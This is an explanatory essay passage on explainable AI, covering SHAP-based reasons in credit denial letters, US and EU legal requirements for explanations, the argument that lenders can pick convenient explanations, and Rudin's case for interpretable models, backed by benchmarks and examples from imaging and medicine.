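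The comments describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. The average can come from all applicants, or from those whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and requires 125 to pass:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
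|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 35 | −25 | 17 | −7 |
| Payment record | 30 | 45 | −15 | 44 | −14 |
| Use of existing credit | 20 | 32 | −12 | 31 | −11 |
| Income | 26 | 36 | −10 | 34 | −8 |
| Total | 86 | 148 | −62 | 126 | −40 |

Because the score is a sum of separate factors, these gaps are exactly the marginal SHAP values with the comparison group as the background data. The choice of baseline therefore determines which reasons the letter lists. If the letter has room for two reasons, a lender that compares the applicant with everyone lists credit history and payment record, while a lender that compares the applicant with people who barely passed lists payment record and use of existing credit, and both letters follow the comments.

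The second comparison seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, since it shows how they differ from people who barely got the loan. Neither comparison shows what would be enough to pass. This applicant is 39 points short, and matching the average payment record of those who barely passed would add only 14.

A lender that uses a deep network has more decisions to make, because the network's score isn't a sum of separate factors. The lender has to choose a definition of SHAP values. One reason to prefer marginal values is that the comments require the stated reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored, whereas conditional values can assign a nonzero value to a column that the model never reads. The lender also has to accept some way of dividing joint effects. Shapley's equal split can keep two factors that matter only together off the list of reasons, as in the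 earlier example of credit history and credit use.

Next, the lender has to combine columns into reasons that a person can recognise, and no formula determines which columns belong together. Suppose three columns about late payments have SHAP values of −4 each and income has −10. Income ranks first if every column is ranked separately, but it falls behind if the lender groups the three columns as "payment record", which totals −12.

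Finally, the lender turns the ranking into words, which removes most of the numerical detail. The comments allow the lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. They also require the lender to disclose a real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear. Under this rule, faithfulness matters more than plausibility, whereas the firm that rejected LIME for being unintuitive put plausibility first.

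That firm converted its Shapley values to percentages and planned to present them in explanations such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". When Bhatt and colleagues interviewed the firm, it did not yet give applicants these explanations as reasons, although customer support staff could use them. The percentages are easy to misread. If three factors have SHAP values of −11, +6 and −3, their absolute values add up to 20, so the first factor's share is 55%, even though it lowered the score by more than the net change of −8.

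Lenders refuse some applications for reasons outside the score, and no attribution of the score can show those reasons. If a lender automatically rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy, the letter must name the bankruptcy. If an application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from the employee's review, not from a SHAP plot of the score, which would explain the stage that the applicant passed.

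### The status of the US guidance

The CFPB followed its 2022 circular on complex algorithms with *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which added that lenders could not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if that reason did not accurately identify why they had refused the applicant. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) covers dozens of documents on many subjects. The bureau wrote that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and its own enforcement, and that guidance is generally not binding. It did not specifically find that the two circulars had misread the law, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

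The bureau may already have replaced them. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that it issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, and that the circular requires lenders using machine learning to give specific and accurate reasons even when their model is uninterpretable. Liput runs a company that sells risk management to the mortgage industry, and a trade column is weaker evidence than the circular itself. But Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons with or without a circular.

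The bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. The law firm Cooley lists three changes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the largest of which removes liability for policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent. None concerns the statement of reasons.

US law therefore requires lenders to provide a short list of the factors that counted most, which is close to an attribution. It does not require SHAP values, and it lets lenders choose between baselines that can produce different lists.

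### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) wrote that the Court of Justice would have to settle the matter.

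The Court did so in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the dispute over a €10 phone contract described in the first section. It required the company to describe the procedure, and added that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

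A SHAP plot alone does not meet either description. It ranks the person's data by influence on the score, but it does not show how the company obtained the data, what the company did with the score, or what change would have altered the result. In the earlier example of a €30,000 threshold, applicants who needed very different rises in income had the same SHAP value. Running the model on changed data would show directly which changes alter the result.

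The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank that buys a scoring model, to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. Bordt and colleagues, who analysed an earlier draft of the Act, read the article as requiring transparency about how the system works, but not necessarily an explanation of each prediction. The final text keeps the same aim. SHAP values could help a bank interpret a score, but they don't measure how often the scores are wrong.

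Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 also requires developers to disclose that feature rankings can reverse when a model is retrained, because it covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances that create risks. This is an interpretation, since the article doesn't mention feature rankings.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which was not in the draft, applies to people who believe that a high-risk system's output has seriously harmed them. It gives them the right to a clear explanation from the organisation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It may therefore matter most when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score, since the GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means. An attribution could help identify the main elements of the decision, but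 it cannot show the system's role, such as whether the employee was free to overrule the score.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For uses such as credit scoring, they would apply from December 2027 at the latest. A bank's present duties under Article 13 depend on whether that postponement became law.

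### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues object to using post-hoc explanations for any of these legal purposes. When developers debug a model, or a company builds a diagnostic tool with doctors, everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. But a bank and a refused applicant have opposing interests. The applicant may want to challenge the decision, and the bank would rather give an explanation that is hard to challenge. The bank can do this without lying, because it can choose from many defensible explanations.

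The bank can choose both the explanation method and the model, and either choice can change the explanation. On a standard income dataset, LIME, two versions of SHAP and a method based on counterfactuals (changed inputs that reverse the decision) gave markedly different attributions for the same prediction. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions matched.

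The bank can also choose the background data, and that choice can hide discrimination. Suppose a model subtracts 10 points from every woman's score. A woman's marginal SHAP value for sex is −5 if half of the background rows are women, but 0 if all of them are, because replacing her entry for sex with another woman's doesn't change the score. The bank could defend the all-female background as a comparison with similar applicants.

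The Court of Justice suggested telling applicants what change would have reversed the decision, but this also lets the lender choose which explanation to give. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset. A bank could pick one that mentions savings and leave out one that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who could check the explanations would not need them. Testing whether an explanation matches the model requires running the model on chosen inputs, and an examiner who can do that can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. With access to the source code, the examiner could also detect deliberate manipulation, but could not tell which of several defensible explanations was right. Bordt and colleagues conclude that these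 explanations are "either trivial or harmful" when the parties' interests conflict.

Han and colleagues showed that the methods disagree because they measure different things. Bordt and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it supports their argument, because the bank chooses what to measure. Their reply holds unless the law makes that choice.

Regulators could prescribe a definition and a background. The US comments partly do this by requiring any other method of choosing reasons to give results substantially similar to one of the two comparisons. But those comparisons gave different letters in the scorecard example, so a stricter rule would have to name one. The bank would still choose the model, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could show that a network that predicts well has the wrong design.

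Legal penalties might also keep a bank honest. Bordt and colleagues argue that an explainer has little reason to tell the truth in a single exchange, when no future trust is at stake. But a bank deals with its regulator for years, and giving a false reason breaks the law. Both facts discourage it from inventing reasons more than from reporting them selectively.

The argument about redundancy is weaker for applicants than for examiners, because an applicant cannot run the bank's model. A letter that cites "payment record" prompts the applicant to check that record for mistakes. Comparing approval rates would not reveal that one missed payment belonged to somebody else with the same name. To help the applicant find such a mistake, the reasons in the letter must include the factor that contains it, though they don't have to be the only correct reasons.

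An applicant can't tell whether the bank left that factor out, but someone with access to the bank's system could if the bank had kept the model, the method and the background rows it used for that letter.

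## Explaining a black box compared with using an interpretable model

The points scorecard in the previous section needed no explanation method because each factor's points were its contribution to the decision. If a lender can predict defaults as well with a scorecard, it has little reason to use a neural network and then argue about which SHAP values describe it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for choosing the interpretable model.

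### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on some inputs. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell who they are. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

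A second model can produce the same outputs as a black box using different features, so matching the outputs isn't enough to explain the black box. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, with race as one of the features, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the fitted model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

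A black box's output is also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. The score also requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

An interpretable model can be very short. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best small set of if-then rules, produced three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for males aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else they predict no arrest. On the Broward County data, these rules produced false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS did, and a defendant could check the result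 by hand.

Rudin expects simple, accurate models to exist in many fields because of the Rashomon property, which means that many models are about equally accurate. When this holds, at least one of them is probably simple. This gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists. An interpretable model can also lead to better data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

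The argument applies only to high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts handwriting recognition and online advertising as low-stakes, and treats a decision as high-stakes if even one wrong answer could be too many. For some high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task.

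### Whether a simplification has to be unreliable

Several philosophers accept that post-hoc explanations simplify but argue that they can still be useful. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher compares them to idealised scientific models, which help people understand their subject even though they misrepresent it. A physicist who calculates with a frictionless slope learns something true about real slopes. Emily Sullivan makes a similar reply to Rudin, and Oh and Jin cite her for the point that an idealisation can be false and still valuable.

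Rudin's first step also depends on the kind of explanation. LIME approximates the model with a linear formula, which gives wrong outputs wherever the model differs from it. A SHAP value isn't meant to copy the model. If income's exact SHAP value is 0.4, that number is a correct average but leaves out nearly everything else, so "incomplete" is a fairer word for it than "wrong". Rudin comes close to accepting this by proposing that people call many of these outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

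For stand-in models, the comparison with physics supports Rudin's argument as much as the philosophers'. Engineers can rely on the ideal gas law because they know it fails at high pressure. A lender could use an explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time if it knew that all the disagreements concerned, say, applicants over 70. LIME users may get an average measure of fit, but this doesn't show where the errors are. Sullivan herself concluded in 2024 that leading feature-importance methods fall short of successful idealisation. A simplified explanation can be reliable, but someone has to establish where it holds, and nobody has done this for most attributions.

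One way to test a simplified explanation is to see whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should do this for related inputs. Explanations can meet this standard to different degrees. In similar tests, saliency maps helped people predict the behaviour of the husky and wolf model described earlier, but not that of the fox model.

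### The cost in accuracy for tables

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a leading interpretable model for tabular data. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes it as an additive model that uses boosted trees to learn one curve for each feature. It usually also includes terms for some pairs of features.

TabArena, a public benchmark, compares EBMs with black boxes. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 of 1,053 datasets and found that neural networks matched or outperformed boosted trees. Newer networks have moved well ahead. The table shows five of the 99 methods in the October 2026 rankings, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces.

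| Method | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (pretrained network) | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

Elo is the rating system used in chess. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that the difference between two ratings determines how often one method should beat the other, and that TabArena fixes a standard random forest at 1,000. If method A's rating is Δ points higher than method B's, then

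probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

By this formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 66% of classification datasets (predicting a category) and 89% of regression datasets (predicting a number). LimiX-2 should beat the EBM on 98% of all datasets. Rudin's claim that algorithms differ little on structured data still looks reasonable for classification with boosted trees, but not for regression or for the newest networks.

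Elo reflects how often a model wins but not by how much, so the last column is more useful to someone choosing a model. It shows how much lower the error of the best method for each dataset is than the model's own error, on average. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.90, or an error of 0.10, a gap of 20% means that the best method reaches 0.92. Switching from an EBM to LightGBM closes only a small part of the gap.

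The gap may disappear on a particular task. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a heart disease screening study, reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for boosted trees and 0.8440 for TabICL, a pretrained network. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.005 wouldn't matter. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to produce predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. An organisation can only find out whether the gap exists on its own task by comparing models on its own data, which is a good argument for Rudin's weaker proposal.

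Small decision trees are easier to read than EBMs but probably less accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, with trees limited to six levels of splits. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best, and single trees did clearly worse. In classification, the EBM was only slightly ahead, and most other methods had overlapping results. The study didn't test black boxes such as boosted trees, but its results suggest that replacing boosted trees with one small tree would lose more accuracy than replacing them with an EBM in regression, and perhaps little more in classification.

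These benchmarks may overstate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model, because Erickson and colleagues tested every model on fixed columns. They acknowledge that better-designed features could change the rankings, and Rudin's experience with the electrical grid suggests that a readable model makes such features easier to find. The benchmarks may also understate the loss, because a high-scoring EBM isn't always readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that its pair terms can have such irregular shapes that a practitioner can't check them against expert knowledge. Koike restricts each pair term to a simple hill shape, and on six datasets the restricted models came close to the accuracy of additive models with unrestricted pairs. The EBM in the table also combines several tuned versions, and without that step its overall rating falls to 1,220.

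### Image models that compare parts

Single pixels have no fixed meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would explain nothing. A prototype network instead classifies an image by how much its parts resemble parts of training images. It begins as an ordinary network that turns the photo into a grid, with a list of numbers F(h, w) describing each position. Each class has several prototypes, which are lists of the same length. During training, the program replaces each prototype p with the closest match from a real training image of that class, so a person can look at the stored part. For a new photo, the network calculates

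S(p) = the highest similarity between p and F(h, w) at any position (h, w)

The network then multiplies each of these similarities by a fitted weight and adds the results to get a score for each class. Suppose the sparrow class has a head prototype with a weight of 2 and a wing prototype with a weight of 1. If the best matches in the photo have similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, sparrow scores 2 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.4. If the wren class has the same weights and similarities of 0.5 and 0.8, it scores 1.8, so the network classifies the bird as a sparrow.

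Rudin stresses that the similarities and weights in a prototype network are its actual computation. A reader can also learn more from them than from a saliency map. In one of Rudin's examples, the saliency maps of a dog photo look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A prototype network would have to show which stored parts of a flute it had matched.

The evidence on accuracy comes mainly from people who design such networks. Rudin reported early on that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, report that a new version achieved leading accuracy on tests with closely similar categories. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) took a different approach in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* and acknowledge a "reasonable trade-off in performance".

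An interpretable model's explanation can mislead even when the reasons it lists are part of the computation. Jia and colleagues describe "prototype collapse", in which several prototypes of a class come to respond to the same small region. An explanation for "sparrow" may then appear to list four reasons when all four are the bird's head. They attribute this to ordinary training, which pushes the descriptions of all images in a class towards a single average. Their version of the network forces the prototypes of a class to point in different directions and penalizes prototypes that respond to overlapping areas.

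The grid also comes from a deep network, which is still a black box. A match shows that two parts have similar descriptions, but not whether the colour, the shape or something invisible to people made them similar. In a transformer, the description of one patch can also contain information from the rest of the image, as Jeanneret and colleagues warn, so a box around the bird's head may not enclose everything the network used.

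One attention-based image model is designed so that patches of the image can't exchange information. A class token collects a contribution from each patch, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. However, the attention weight on each patch still depends on the other patches, so covering one patch can change the contributions of the rest. A map of these contributions correctly accounts for one prediction, but it doesn't show what would happen if the image changed. SHAP values have the same limitation.

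### Validation instead of explanation

Some medical researchers think doctors need neither kind of explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor that a particular decision is right. They recommended testing models thoroughly, both on the original hospital's patients and elsewhere, and warned against making explanations a condition for using a model. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood, because trials show that they work.

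The experiments described earlier support their doubts about explanations for individual patients, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians against a biased model or to help untrained people judge moles.

But validation can miss a bad cue that works at every hospital where the model is tested. Oh and Jin give the example of how a patient is positioned for an X-ray. Suppose one model detects disease, another detects positioning, and the two cues agree for every patient in every available dataset. The models then make identical predictions, so neither the existing tests nor more data of the same kind can distinguish them. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one could distinguish them, but researchers might have to create that case by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

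Someone has to suspect positioning before looking for such a case. A saliency map that highlights the shoulders could prompt that suspicion, but it would not show that the shoulders are a wrong cue. Rudin describes a similar problem with a network that picked up the word "portable" on X-rays, which described the equipment and not the patient. Rudin writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem, and so concedes that post-hoc tools can help find faults.

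Another reply is that a model's test results are averages, while a doctor often knows something about a patient that the database does not contain. With a readable score, the doctor can see whether the model already counts that fact. This reply depends on the model being readable, because a heatmap doesn't show how much to adjust a risk of 30% for a fact the model never received.

The case for validation is therefore a strong argument against showing heatmaps at the bedside, but it gives developers little reason to stop looking inside models. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam largely agree, since they think explanations can be useful for developing and auditing models.

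### What a model can teach about the world

Scientists who explain a model usually want to understand the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation do not show how the world produces an outcome, even when the model uses no wrong cues and its predictions match nature on every possible input.

Even a faithful explanation of a model may not describe the process the model predicts. Suppose a natural process adds 1 to a quantity and squares the result, giving (x + 1)². A model that calculates x² + 2x + 1 always gives the same answer by different steps, so a faithful account of those steps would be wrong about the process. Another model might use the same steps as the process, but a scientist with only the predictions and the explanation couldn't tell which model she had, so she would be right about the process only by luck.

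One possible answer is to build known causes into the model so that it can represent only certain mechanisms. Oh and Jin reply that the knowledge then comes from whoever imposed the restriction. The model could still carry out each permitted step in its own way.

This argument also applies to interpretable models. If the pneumonia model from the first section were a rule list, anyone could see that it linked asthma to a lower risk, but not why. Replacing a network with a readable model removes doubt about what the model does, but doesn't explain why the patterns it learned exist in the world.

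Sullivan is more hopeful about learning from opaque models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that the main obstacle is a lack of evidence for the link between a model and its subject, not the model's complexity. Dermatologists already have much evidence linking a mole's appearance to disease, so a network that recognises skin cancer can add to their understanding. In both her account and Oh and Jin's, the decisive evidence comes from outside the model. Oh and Jin also borrow Sullivan's distinction between explaining how something could work, which an attribution can help to do, and explaining how it actually works. Drug researchers could reasonably use SHAP values to choose which genes to test next, but not to conclude which genes cause a disease.

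### Where no interpretable equivalent is known

The advice to use an interpretable model helps only if someone can build one. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose co-authors include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but accept that post-hoc methods, though imperfect, are often the only tools available for language models and other large general-purpose models. This concession narrows the dispute but leaves intact the case against black-box credit scores and arrest predictions. An auditor who receives a finished model also has to work with imperfect tools, because the auditor can't choose a different model.

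This concession may not always hold. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters trained by Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. A program first labelled the training text with over 33,000 concepts that people can understand. The network then had to pass its results through a layer of such concepts just before producing each word, so a word's score is an exact sum of contributions. Amplifying or suppressing a concept changes what the model writes.

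Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability. In separate experiments at different scales, adding the concept layer caused a small loss that did not grow with the amount of computation. If that continues to hold, it would undermine the assumption that the most capable models have to be opaque.

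However, part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, and an ordinary transformer still calculates how strongly each concept is present. A reader could learn that the concept "medical advice" raised a word's score, but not how the network detected that concept in the text. Steerling-8B is therefore still a black box by the strict test from the first section, in which a person steps through every calculation, although its last stage is readable.

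### What would count as understanding

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards of understanding. For Rudin, a person understands a model when they can see how its variables work together to produce the output. That requires a small model, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The three arrest rules meet this standard, but an EBM with 200 curves would not, even though each curve is easy to read.

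Defenders of post-hoc explanations require less understanding. On Fleisher's account, a loan officer could understand a network through a simplified picture of the few factors that matter most, if the picture is accurate enough for the officer's purpose. The prediction test measures this by checking whether seeing the explanation makes the officer better at predicting what the network will do with the next application. Oh and Jin also discuss "functional understanding", which means knowing what something is for without knowing how it works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam would let a doctor use a model with no more understanding than that, as long as its test results were good.

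Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly marks a breast lesion the radiologist has already found. The map faithfully shows which part of the image the model used, but it leaves out what the radiologist needs to know: whether the model relied on the lesion's edge or its density, and whether to order a biopsy.
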